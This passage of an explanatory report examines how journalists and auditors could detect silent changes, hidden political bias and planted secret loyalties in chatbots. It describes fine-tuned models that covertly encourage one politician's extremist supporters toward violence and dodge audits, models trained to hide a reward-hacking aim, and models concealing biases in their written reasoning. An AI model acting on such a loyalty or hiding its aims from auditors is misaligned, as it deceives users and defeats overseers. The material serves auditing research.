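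The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. For 20 topics this gives 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the round to at most 5%. The p-value of 0.003 from the earlier example would no longer be significant. Over ten rounds there are 200 tests, and the threshold falls to 0.00025. The newspaper would then need far more than 1,000 shuffles, since one extreme shuffle in 1,000 already gives p = 0.001. Extra shuffles are easy to run because they reuse the same answers. The correction's main drawback is that a stricter threshold misses more small changes.

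The newspaper could instead treat the first alarm as a reason to test again. If an unchanged chatbot has a 5% chance of failing each of two independent tests, it has a 0.25% chance of failing both, the same as the corrected threshold for 20 topics. The newspaper should save a spare set of March answers for the second test, because if the first set happened to be unusual, every later batch would look different from it.

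*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a method for continuous monitoring. The test starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets on predictable differences between the old and current models' outputs. If the model hasn't changed, the bets make no profit on average. To keep the chance of a false alarm within 5% however long the monitoring lasts, the test reports a change only when the money has grown 20-fold. The tester can also set a tolerance so that small changes don't count. The experiments covered toxic language and translation, so the test's performance on political answers is unknown. The test also requires both models' outputs on a stream of new prompts, which are difficult for outsiders to get once a company has withdrawn the old model.

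### Silent changes in real services

Unannounced changes are common enough to make false alarms a practical problem. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked 189 endpoints (the addresses through which software reaches a model) every hour for more than four months. They sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens. These probabilities fluctuate a little, so the researchers compared each day's average with the next day's and flagged only very large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes, including one at xAI and none at OpenAI. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details.

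In the laboratory, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, disclosed the probabilities the method needs. *You've Changed* (2025) instead compares features of ordinary text, such as word count and the proportion of long words.

The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) also needs only the model's text. It uses prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to begin the model's answer. A tiny change to the model can break this near-tie, so that the model always begins with the same word. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one. Hourly checks would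 cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

None of these methods can distinguish a political change from a switch to a new graphics card, but the newspaper could use them to decide when to run a slower test of political answers. They would probably have missed the instructions that users found in Grok in February and May 2025, because they use the developer API.

Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, used the consumer apps. For 30 days shortly before the 2026 US midterm elections, Vasilyev had chatbots from Mistral, Google and Anthropic score 40 actions by recent presidents, from -5 for very harmful to +5 for very beneficial. Each chatbot did this twice a day, and also rated 15 possible reforms. The results revealed three changes in the services:

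- Mistral's scores became milder on 27 September, and its confidence fell by about one point on a five-point scale. The company's release notes described a new interface, but the main sign in the app was a renamed option.
- Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different date for the end of its training knowledge on six days. On those days it also wrote longer comments and expected less benefit from the reforms.
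- Claude Opus 5 became much more neutral on five days between 15 and 21 September. The share of actions that it scored as zero rose to 8% at one setting and 14% at another, from a usual level of 2.5% or less.

The Opus episode ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and its cause is unknown. Scores moved toward zero for both Democratic and Republican administrations, so there is no sign that anyone was favouring a party. But the chatbot's political judgments did change for several days before an election, and people reading Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 could not have detected this, because the prompt stayed the same throughout the month.

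Vasilyev found these changes only afterwards and chose the unusual Opus days by looking at the data, which can make a chance pattern seem significant. To guard against this, Vasilyev also compared all the days before the Opus 5.5 release with all the days after it. Eleven of 12 measures still differed at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce fewer than one such difference on average.

### Whether anyone monitors continuously

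A few groups have tracked models' answers to political questions over long periods. According to Vasilyev's summary, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) questioned 12 models almost daily and found both gradual drift and sudden shifts, some of which matched no known update. *Changing Tunes* (Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude political questions weekly for 36 weeks. The models' answers drifted slightly to the right, often when a company released a new model.

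AI Watchman comes closest to a permanent public monitor. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which is designed to ask models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia pages on 421 subjects and to publish how often they refuse. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's rate for abortion pages rose from 0% to 20%, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion medication. OpenAI announced no change of policy on abortion.

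These percentages come from few pages, and the rise for GPT-5 amounted to only two pages. The researchers then sent some pages 100 times each to GPT-4.1, whose abortion refusals had also risen. It explicitly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the monitor had never recorded a refusal for that page. The researchers conclude that refusals probably did increase. But they had not run the same repeated test earlier, so GPT-4.1 may already have been close to refusing some of those pages in August.

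AI Watchman would also miss a chatbot that answers every question but with a political slant. No published project appears to run Kröger and Barkett's test on a schedule, and they simulated only single before-and-after comparisons. Metaxa and Engler wrote in August 2026 that long-term monitoring of language models was "in its infancy". Metaxa helped build AI Watchman and has an interest in seeing such work funded, but the description fits the record. DailyBench, which tested the general abilities of five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

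Metaxa and Engler say cost is the most immediate barrier, since each prompt must be repeated 15 to 25 times and thorough monitoring would cover many models, topics and languages. They also worry that AI companies might sue researchers, as some social media companies have done.

Monitoring one chatbot on one issue would be much cheaper. Asking five questions 20 times each produces 100 answers a day. At 300 tokens per answer and $12 per million tokens, the price Chauvin and colleagues used for GPT-4.1's output, ten weeks of daily checks would cost about $25. But that is the cost of getting answers through the developer connection. To catch an instruction that exists only in the app, someone would have to question the app itself, as Vasilyev did 20 times a day for a month.

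## An experiment with models secretly loyal to a politician

Regular monitoring catches a bias only if the questions bring it out. The newspaper could ask about the wealth tax every day and see nothing unusual if the chatbot's answers changed only for users who had said they were undecided. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models that serve one politician in a particular situation and behave normally otherwise, then tested how well auditors could find the planted behaviour.

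### Loyalty, principal and activation condition

A *secret loyalty* is a trained tendency to advance one actor's interests covertly while otherwise behaving normally. That actor, the *principal*, could be a politician, a foreign government or an executive at the company that makes the model. The *activation condition* is the circumstances in which the planted behaviour appears. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that public scrutiny and market pressure may be able to deal with loyalties a company states openly, but that secret ones need technical defences.

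The same paper sets out a research agenda and places secret loyalties on two scales. *Activation breadth* describes when the model acts on its loyalty, from only after a single cue, such as a password, to whenever it finds an opportunity in any conversation. *Action breadth* describes what the model does, from giving one fixed response to doing whatever it judges would help its principal most. A chatbot that adds a set sentence about jobs whenever someone types "wealth tax" would be at the narrow end of both scales. A chatbot at the wide end of both might notice that a user asking about pensions owns a small business and decide on its own to mention investors leaving the country.

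A narrow secret loyalty is much like an ordinary backdoor, where the attacker chooses both the cue and the response. With a broad one, the attacker chooses only whom the model serves. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* argues that a broad loyalty is probably harder to train, because the model has to learn a goal and apply it in new situations. A commenter on that post disagreed, saying that a modern model already knows what the Chinese Communist Party wants and how a secret supporter would act. The question remains open because most of the models researchers have built so far have fairly narrow loyalties.

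Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls for researchers to build sample models across both scales and try existing defences on them. It also calls for research into which ways of planting a loyalty are practical, whether an attacker could compromise the safety software that monitors a model, and how to find and remove a loyalty. Lamerton and Roger's experiment covers part of the first two tasks.

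### Three models that help one politician's extremists

Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. They call the politician A. The activation condition was evidence that the user held extreme views that would benefit A if acted on. When a conversation met this condition, the model encouraged the user to act, even if that meant sabotage or political violence.

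Slightly more inputs can trigger this loyalty than a password would allow, because people can reveal extreme views in many different words. The model's range of actions is narrow because the experimenters chose them in advance. In one example, a user felt helpless about A's situation but showed no extreme intent, and the 7B model suggested supporting advocacy groups. It refused to help an extremist who backed a different politician, but gave encouragement and practical steps to one who backed A.

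The researchers tested each model on 200 new conversations that met the condition, and another AI model judged the answers. The planted behaviour appeared in 70.0% of conversations with the smallest model, 69.5% with the middle one and 70.0% with the largest. When the conversation concerned A but didn't meet the condition, the behaviour appeared at most 2.5% of the time. In 100 conversations about other politicians, it appeared at most once. The researchers checked 50 of the judge's decisions by hand and agreed with 45. The other five were false positives, so the true rates are probably a little lower than 70%.

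In ordinary conversations the trained models behaved almost identically to the originals. Lamerton and Roger measured the difference with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token. If the original gives token v the probability P(v) and the trained model gives it Q(v), the divergence is the sum of P(v) × ln(P(v)/Q(v)) over all tokens, and it is zero when the probabilities are identical. The average for all three models was below 0.005. The divergence would be about 0.005 if the original gave two words a 50% probability each and the trained model gave them 55% and 45%. A user chatting about recipes or homework would be very unlikely to notice the difference.

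A fourth model, a cruder 7B version, was less selective. It showed the behaviour in 19 of 100 conversations about other politicians, mostly ones who resembled A, though given the judge's errors the real number was probably nearer 13. A careless attacker would therefore leave more evidence for an auditor to find.

### What auditors found at each level of knowledge

Lamerton and Roger gave auditors five levels of information. At each level they tried five fixed techniques, with ten written prompts per technique and three answers to each prompt. The last column of the table below gives the range of detection rates across the techniques and the three main models.

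| Level | What the auditor knows | What the auditor is looking for | Detection by fixed techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | Any hidden objective | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | Principal, condition and behaviour | 0% |
| 3 | The above, plus the activation condition | Principal and behaviour | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the principal | Condition and behaviour | 0–17% |
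| 5 | Everything | Confirmation | 0–33% |

The simplest technique was to ask the model whom it served. The auditors also began the model's reply or private notes with an admission and let the model continue. They had it complete raw text outside the chat format, and write both sides of a conversation in case it questioned itself. Most of these techniques need a developer connection or a downloaded copy of the model, since a chat app doesn't normally let users write the start of an answer.

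Across the first three levels, the three models gave 1,350 answers and the auditors detected the loyalty in none of them. They didn't detect it even in the cruder version. Once the auditors knew who the politician was, direct questions worked best, with 5 detections in 30 answers from the 7B model and 3 in 30 from each of the others. Writing the start of the reply never worked at this level on the three main models. Across all five techniques, Lamerton and Roger detected the loyalty in 7 of 150 answers from the small model, 5 of 150 from the middle one and 9 of 150 from the large one.

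The scoring may partly explain why knowing the activation condition didn't help at all. The judge's instructions required an answer to name A, describe the condition and show the model encouraging extreme acts. At level 4 the auditor's own prompts supplied the name, so the model had less to reveal. Strict scoring made sense because models under pressure often invent secret loyalties, much as Grok invented explanations of its own instructions. The judge flagged 106 answers across all the tests, and only 71 held up when the researchers read them.

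Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated tool from Anthropic in which one AI model plays users in long conversations with the model under test. They ran 20 audits per model at each level, and the planted behaviour never appeared at the first three levels. Petri's scores for worrying conduct were about the same for trained and untrained models until the auditor was given full information.

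*Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* reports a later experiment that gave the 1.5B model a wider range of actions. Fixed techniques still detected nothing at the first three levels. When the auditor knew the politician's identity, the techniques succeeded 10% of the time on the original model, and 12% and 19% on two wider versions.

### Untrained models that also looked loyal

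At level 5, Petri played angry, disillusioned supporters of A who were ready to take extreme action. The planted behaviour appeared in 8 of 20 audits of the small model, 10 of 20 for the middle one and 8 of 20 for the large one. These results do not show that the auditors succeeded, because the untrained 1.5B model appeared loyal in 14 of 20 audits.

Nobody had made that model loyal to anyone. The planted behaviour is helping with a harmful request, and a small model with weak safeguards often does that no matter who benefits. Petri mentioned only A in these conversations, so all the help went to A's supporters. An auditor who tested only for loyalty to A could have accused an innocent company.

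The solution is to change the politician and keep everything else the same, as Chen and colleagues did with party names on parliamentary motions. When Lamerton and Roger put four other politicians in A's place, the 7B model scored higher for A on three of Petri's four measures. The fixed techniques found signs of loyalty in 9 of 50 answers about A and in 2 to 4 of 50 about each of the others. With so few answers, that gap could be partly luck, but it is consistent with Petri's results. This check worked only with full information. When Petri was given the politician but not the activation condition, A did not stand out.

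A well-guarded commercial chatbot would normally refuse to help anyone plan violence, so if it helped only A's supporters, the contrast would be much clearer than it was with Qwen.

### The cost of searching without a suspect

An auditor who doesn't know the principal could test guesses. Suppose the auditor lists 100 politicians and 50 possible activation conditions, and runs each combination 20 times, as Lamerton and Roger did with Petri. That makes 100 × 50 × 20 = 100,000 audits. Each is a long conversation that a person or a model then has to judge.

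Lamerton and Roger call a brute-force search of even a moderately broad range "computationally prohibitive". *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* counts about 25 high-priority principals, mainly senior officials and the leaders of AI companies, or 500 to 2,000 if it includes all the technical insiders who could tamper with training. But it calls either number "tractably small".

These views differ less than they seem to, because the optimistic count includes only principals, not the conditions and runs needed to test each one. With 50 conditions and 20 runs each, 25 principals would still require 25,000 audits, and 2,000 would require two million. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* makes the similar point that an auditor can test a guess about a password by typing it once, while testing for loyalty means comparing behaviour across many situations.

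At an assumed price of $1 each, 100,000 audits would cost $100,000, which is too much for most newspapers but trivial for a government or a large AI company. An auditor could also start with five runs per combination, or 25,000 audits, and repeat only the promising cases. If the right combination shows the behaviour half the time, five runs would miss it only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). But testing each of the 5,000 combinations at a 5% threshold would produce about 250 false alarms.

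The harder problem, which money doesn't solve, is thinking of the right condition. If it isn't among the 50, all 100,000 audits could find nothing. Even an auditor who lists the right politician and the right condition could still miss the behaviour. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7B models on data in which harmless conversations far outnumbered the planted ones. These models showed the behaviour in 55.5% to 64.5% of the researchers' own test conversations. But when Petri was given both the politician and the condition, it brought out the behaviour in only 3 of 20 audits of one model and in none of the 20 audits of each of the other two.

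Having a suspect makes the search much smaller. The owner of the wealth-tax chatbot has an obvious interest in the vote, so the newspaper could test one principal under 50 conditions, which takes 1,000 audits. Comparing different companies' models could also help to find a suspect. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that an attacker who corrupts one company's model probably hasn't corrupted its rivals', so a model that treats one politician differently than all the other models do deserves a closer look. But ordinary slant would also produce many such differences, as when Grok and GPT picked opposite parties in the same US races.

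### Screening the training data

Someone who can read the training data doesn't need to guess who the principal is. Lamerton and Roger took 100 random conversations from each of three training sets and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, to rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5. They didn't tell it about A or secret loyalties.

| Share of planted conversations in the training set | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, planted |
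|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

These counts are very small. The result in the last row depends on a single conversation, and another random sample of 100 might have contained no top-rated planted example. Percentages calculated from the table (71%, 60% and 33%) would suggest more precision than the experiment had.

Still, the result is encouraging, because a human would have needed to read only 15 conversations in total to find nine planted ones. *Narrow secret loyalty dodges black box audits*, an earlier account of the same project, argues that a model giving practical guidance for political violence has no innocent explanation in this kind of training data, so one example would be enough to start an investigation.

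The table also gives a rough idea of how screening would work on a larger set with a smaller share of planted conversations. The screening model gave its top rating to two harmless conversations each time, or about 2%. It gave the same rating to nine planted conversations, or about 40% of the roughly 22 that a random hundred from each set should contain altogether. If only one conversation in 1,000 were planted and those rates held, about one top-rated conversation in 50 would be planted. Reviewers could manage that, but only if they screened the whole set, because a random sample of 100 would contain a planted conversation less than 10% of the time.

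The screening worked because the planted conversations were blatant. The files that Graham and colleagues got past OpenAI's moderation looked like ordinary economics, and so would examples that taught a chatbot to dwell on the costs of a wealth tax. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* describes a more troubling experiment, called Phantom Transfer, in which training text made models more favourable to the United Kingdom even after the researchers had removed every explicit reference to the country. A screening model given an exact description of the method couldn't prevent this.

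### Which way the limits cut

Most of the experiment's limits could make detection in real products either easier or harder than these results suggest.

Even the largest of the three models is far less capable than a leading commercial model. When the auditor knew everything, the fixed techniques detected the loyalty in 25 of 150 answers from the 32B model and 7 of 150 from the 1.5B model. A loyalty may therefore become easier to confirm as models grow. But a much more capable model might recognise an audit and behave normally until it ended. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

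Zero detections in 150 answers is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 2%. At a rate of 1%, an auditor who sent 5,000 prompts would expect about 50 detections. Real audits could therefore do better than these results suggest, but only if someone recognised the few revealing answers among thousands.

The loyal behaviour appeared less often in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own tests. Lamerton and Roger suggest that a well-resourced attacker could close this gap, which would make the threat worse. But a loyalty that activated more reliably with real users would also activate more reliably for auditors posing as those users, which would offset some of the attacker's gain.

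Apart from screening the data, the researchers used only black-box methods, which don't look inside the model. They expect that examining a model's internal activity may work better. Their results therefore provide little evidence about what auditors with full access to a company's models could find.

Encouraging violence is an extreme behaviour, so it is rare and hard to trigger but easy to recognise. Political slant is easier to trigger, since any question about the tax might bring it out, but harder to recognise, because a single answer rarely proves anything. The experiment is therefore a better guide to a model that incites a few dangerous people than to one that tries to win a referendum.

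### Whether a slant that sways voters would be easier to find

To change the result of a vote, a chatbot has to influence many people, which gives testers many more chances to see the bias. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that this helps. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, trained them not to admit it, and had an AI agent investigate each one and make ten guesses. Using ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. It reliably found flattery and self-promotion, which appeared in nearly every answer.

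One of the 14 behaviours was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that ordinary questioning often failed to bring it out. A political lean can therefore affect every conversation about foreign policy and still escape an auditor who doesn't raise the subject. More varied questions can help a lot. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat and in 15 of 16 when a second AI model generated a wide range of prompts for it. The agent also had no reason to start with politics, whereas a newspaper looking for political bias would.

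A covert slant may not have much effect either. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot they had built. After four weeks of normal use, some participants got a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever it could raise the topic without arousing suspicion. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have a meaningful effect, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to put off customers.

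Even a shift of 0.034 standard deviations could matter in a close vote. If opinions followed a bell curve and the public were evenly split, it would move about 1.4% of the chatbot's users from one side to the other. If one voter in five used the chatbot, that would be roughly 0.3% of all voters.

The experiment may also underestimate what the owner of the wealth-tax chatbot could do. Covert persuasion had little effect mainly because the subject seldom came up. In the ten weeks before a referendum, many users would ask about the tax, and the chatbot could slant its answers without changing the subject. But a newspaper would ask the same questions, so this kind of slant should be much easier to find than the loyalty to A.

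Even if the owner limited the slant to undecided voters, a sensible auditor would pose as one early in the search, because they are an obvious target.

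## Audits with access to training data and model internals

Auditors who can read a model's training data or examine its internal activity depend less on asking the right question. In 2025, Anthropic tested how much such access helps with an *auditing game*. One group of researchers planted a hidden aim in a model, and four teams who didn't know what it was tried to find it. Three teams succeeded, according to Sheshadri and colleagues, but the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not.

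### One aim behind dozens of odd habits

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an audit of a Claude Haiku 3.5 variant that put chocolate into every recipe, asked for tips, broke coding conventions and did dozens of other odd things. An auditor succeeded by identifying the single aim that explained all of this behavior.

That aim was to get high scores from *reward models*, which are programs that score answers during fine-tuning in place of human raters. Reward models can have flaws, such as a preference for some irrelevant detail, and the model exploited these flaws even when the user gained nothing. The researchers had also trained it to conceal its aim, so asking it directly was unlikely to reveal it.

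A politically biased chatbot could present much the same puzzle as this non-political case. The chatbot in the wealth-tax example might quote a pessimistic economist, leave out a revenue estimate and add a caveat about small firms. Each choice has an innocent explanation, and the auditor has to find out whether all three share a cause.

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on deliberate and accidental hidden goals, notes that the auditors in the game identified the model's aim after finding the training data that had implanted it. An auditor who noticed the model adding chocolate to recipes could search the data for recipes and find a text about what reward models prefer. The black-box team could notice the same habit but had no way to trace it to its source.

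That is probably the main reason it failed, though one team's failure could also be due to luck or skill. Human teams can't replay the game once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents that could. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data search and tools for examining the model's internals won 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on its first idea, and pooling many agents' findings raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic found that both data search and the internals tools were key to winning.

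In later tests, Anthropic found that auditors without the training data succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with some of the same kinds of tools for examining the model's internals. The two sets of tests differed in other ways, and Anthropic had developed its earlier agents on the same game it used to score them. Still, the drop suggests that the training data helped auditors more than access to the model's internals did.

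### How the tools work

Unlike a keyword search, which finds exact words, *semantic search* ranks passages by how close their meaning is to the query. An auditor who searched for the costs of taxing the rich could find commissioned answers about investors moving abroad, even if they never mention a tax. The auditor must already suspect something to know what to search for, whereas the screening in Lamerton and Roger's loyalty experiment had a model rate random conversations. Some planted traits can pass data screening, so auditors also need ways to examine the finished model.

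Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, as the model processes text. A *probe* is a simple formula trained to extract one particular fact from them. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability: p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b the constant.

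In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to train probes that tell Republican authors from Democratic ones. The probes read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with 32 layers. Given one random tweet from each party, the probe at layer 18 would give the Republican tweet the higher score about 94% of the time. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it gave the right answer for 64% of the tweets. These figures measure different things, and many of the tweets weren't partisan, but the gap suggests that a model can hold political information that doesn't show in its answers.

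Tam then altered this partisan signal while the model was completing sentences. Shifting it toward the Democratic side made the model describe Medicare for All as "more equitable and effective", while shifting it toward the Republican side produced "a nightmare for taxpayers". Removing the signal didn't reliably make the model neutral, since it then called the policy "a step back for patient care".

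A model that discusses American politics has to be able to tell the parties apart, so finding the signal does little to prove that anyone biased the model. An auditor would have to show that the signal affects answers where it shouldn't, for example by making the model tell Democrats and Republicans different things about the same tax.

Unlike a probe, which finds only what someone trained it to look for, a *sparse autoencoder* needs no target chosen in advance. It is a small extra network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name, such as recipes or government regulation, and an auditor can see which ones are active. In one run of the auditing game, Anthropic's agent used this kind of tool to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often,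 then confirmed the guess by chatting with the model.

*Activation oracles*, a newer tool, are language models that answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), they outperformed the other tools that use model internals on every test in which a model was withholding information, and did at least as well as the best black-box methods on two out of three tests.

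Anthropic's *natural language autoencoder* uses two copies of a model. One describes the activations in words, and the other tries to rebuild them from the description alone, so training favours descriptions that contain enough information to do this. Auditors with this tool but no training data won the auditing game 12 to 15% of the time. That is a clear improvement on 3%, and useful if a company withholds its data, but the auditors still failed in most attempts. Anthropic warns that the descriptions sometimes contain invented details and take too much computation to produce for long transcripts.

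### Success rates in 2026

The auditing game used only one model. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that allows a broader comparison. The table shows how often their AI agent identified the planted behaviour with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Test conversations from Petri | Chat | 30.9% |
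| A second AI model that writes varied texts for the model to continue | Developer connection or weights | 58.0% |
| The same, with the model writing the user's side of a chat | Developer connection or weights | 53.2% |
| The same, with openings for the model's replies | Developer connection or weights | 51.6% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | Weights | 22.3% |

The best tools in this comparison worked without access to the model's internals. Tools that used internals helped with the easiest group of models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The researchers had trained the hardest group on example conversations and then, using the stronger of two methods, trained those models not to confess. In that group, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

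Some of the failures occurred because the agent didn't use the evidence it had. For a model that cheated on impossible programming tasks, the sparse autoencoder found features about the inputs and outputs of competition problems, which pointed almost directly at the answer, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger agent or a human expert might get more out of the same evidence. The tools worked well in one of the political cases, a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Sparse autoencoders raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, and activation oracles raised it to 14 in 16.

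*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score so far, 59%. An *introspection adapter* is a small add-on to a model's weights that makes the model describe what it learned in fine-tuning. The researchers planted known behaviours in about 600 copies of a model and trained a single adapter to make all of them report what they had learned. The next-best tool in their comparison scored 53%. But Sheshadri and colleagues now report 58.0% for their best tool, so the adapter's lead may be very small.

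On a copy of the auditing game's model, the adapter brought out 16 of 52 planted habits, compared with two without it, but the model never stated the aim behind them. The adapter also produces false confessions. When Shenoy and colleagues tested it, 33.0% of answers from models that were deliberately hiding abilities admitted to something of the kind, but so did 15.8% of answers from models that weren't.

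The adapter also works best when auditors have a clean earlier version of the model to start from. For two behaviours that were already in the starting version, the rate of correct reports fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. An owner who planted a bias early and then gave auditors the biased version as their starting point would be harder to catch. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, which compares a model with a reference version, reports large gains on the AuditBench models that learned from documents, but one of its methods stayed near the baseline on those that learned from example conversations.

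AuditBench's results are a reason to doubt that looking at a model's internals is enough, but they can't be used to judge the value of training data because AuditBench didn't test data search. Training data seems to have determined the outcome of the auditing game.

### The case for inside access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that, beyond the ability to query a model, auditors need access to its weights and activations, and to related material such as its code, documentation, training data and the company's own test results.

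One argument for giving auditors access to training data and model internals is that an AI system has far too many possible inputs for anyone to test. Auditors can test only a few, so they can show that a problem exists but can't rule one out. A company that knows the tests can also correct the answers they cover without fixing the underlying cause.

In one of their examples, an auditor worries that a chatbot panders to conservatives and liberals. A hundred even-handed answers would be only mildly reassuring, because the next one might differ. It would be stronger evidence against pandering if no probe could predict a user's side from the model's activations. Tam's results suggest that few models would pass this test, although politicians' tweets are probably much easier to classify than most people's messages.

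Casper and colleagues note that datasets and training details can help trace a problem to an intentional choice. For hidden political bias, this is the most valuable part of their case. A probe or a sparse autoencoder might show that a chatbot treats the wealth tax unusually, but records such as the instructions to raters could show why.

Google objected to source code access in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. The claim is more convincing for performance than for intent, because testers can measure how well a chatbot answers but can't find an internal memo calling for political bias that way.

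Leaks are a more serious worry, because someone who obtained a leading model's weights could copy an extremely expensive product and remove its safeguards. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), warns that outside access can endanger trade secrets and the controls that prevent misuse.

According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, training data and system prompts are among the material that could qualify as trade secrets if their value depends on competitors not having them. A company could reasonably make that claim for a clever method of filtering data. The claim seems much weaker for a sentence telling a chatbot to mention job losses, because rivals could hardly profit from it, but an auditor may have to win that argument before seeing the sentence.

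Casper and colleagues think safeguards can reduce the risk of leaks to about the level that companies already accept from their own staff. They propose three kinds:

- Auditors could run their tools on the company's servers without being able to copy the weights. They could first develop the tests on a mock model and mock data.
- Auditors could work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites.
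- Contracts and law could impose confidentiality, as they do for financial auditors.

The first of these still needs research, because some of the information auditors might request would let them reconstruct the weights. All three would be easier to arrange for training records than for weights, since a person can read the instructions to raters in a locked room without special software.

Auditors with inside access still need to do ordinary testing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum, partly because the results of black-box tests reflect how a system would behave in practice. An auditor who studied only the weights and training data of the wealth-tax chatbot would miss a sentence that the owner had added to the app's system prompt.

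### What written reasoning can prove

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can be revealing, as when Grok 4 displayed its search for Musk's views. But reasoning that contains nothing political doesn't rule out a political influence on the answer.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, whether it agreed with statements from the Political Compass Test. They told it to answer as a Democrat or as a Republican and never to mention this in its reasoning. The Republican instruction raised the share of statements it agreed with by 23.4 percentage points, and the Democratic one by 14.5. The reasoning never mentioned either identity. When the model wasn't told to hide the assigned identity, its reasoning mentioned it 18 to 89% of the time, depending on the identity.

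This shows that a model can conceal a political role when ordered to, but not that models do so unprompted. However, the owner of a chatbot could give such an order in a system prompt, and anyone reading the model's reasoning would then see an apparently neutral argument. Agreement is a crude measure, because the test contains both left-wing and right-wing statements.

Concealment can also occur without anyone ordering it. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of loan applications that differed only in the applicant's religion. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but mentioned religion as a factor in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair, its first answer called the applicant's debts too high and its second called them acceptable, although the figures were identical.

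The researchers found this by comparing decisions, and their method needs only black-box access. One AI model suggests details that might influence a decision, another writes versions of each case with and without them, and a statistical test checks for differences in the decisions that the tested model's reasoning doesn't explain. The method caught 34 of the 40 secret biases that the researchers put into the system prompt of Google's Gemma 3 27B. In the main study, it cost about $97 for each bias it found. It can't catch a bias if no one suggests the detail that triggers it, but it is a much better check for a suspected political bias than reading the model's reasoning.

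Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Davies and Bearman's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that monitoring is substantially harder for GPT-6 Astra than for earlier models. Astra can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects this kind of monitoring to keep getting harder, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*.

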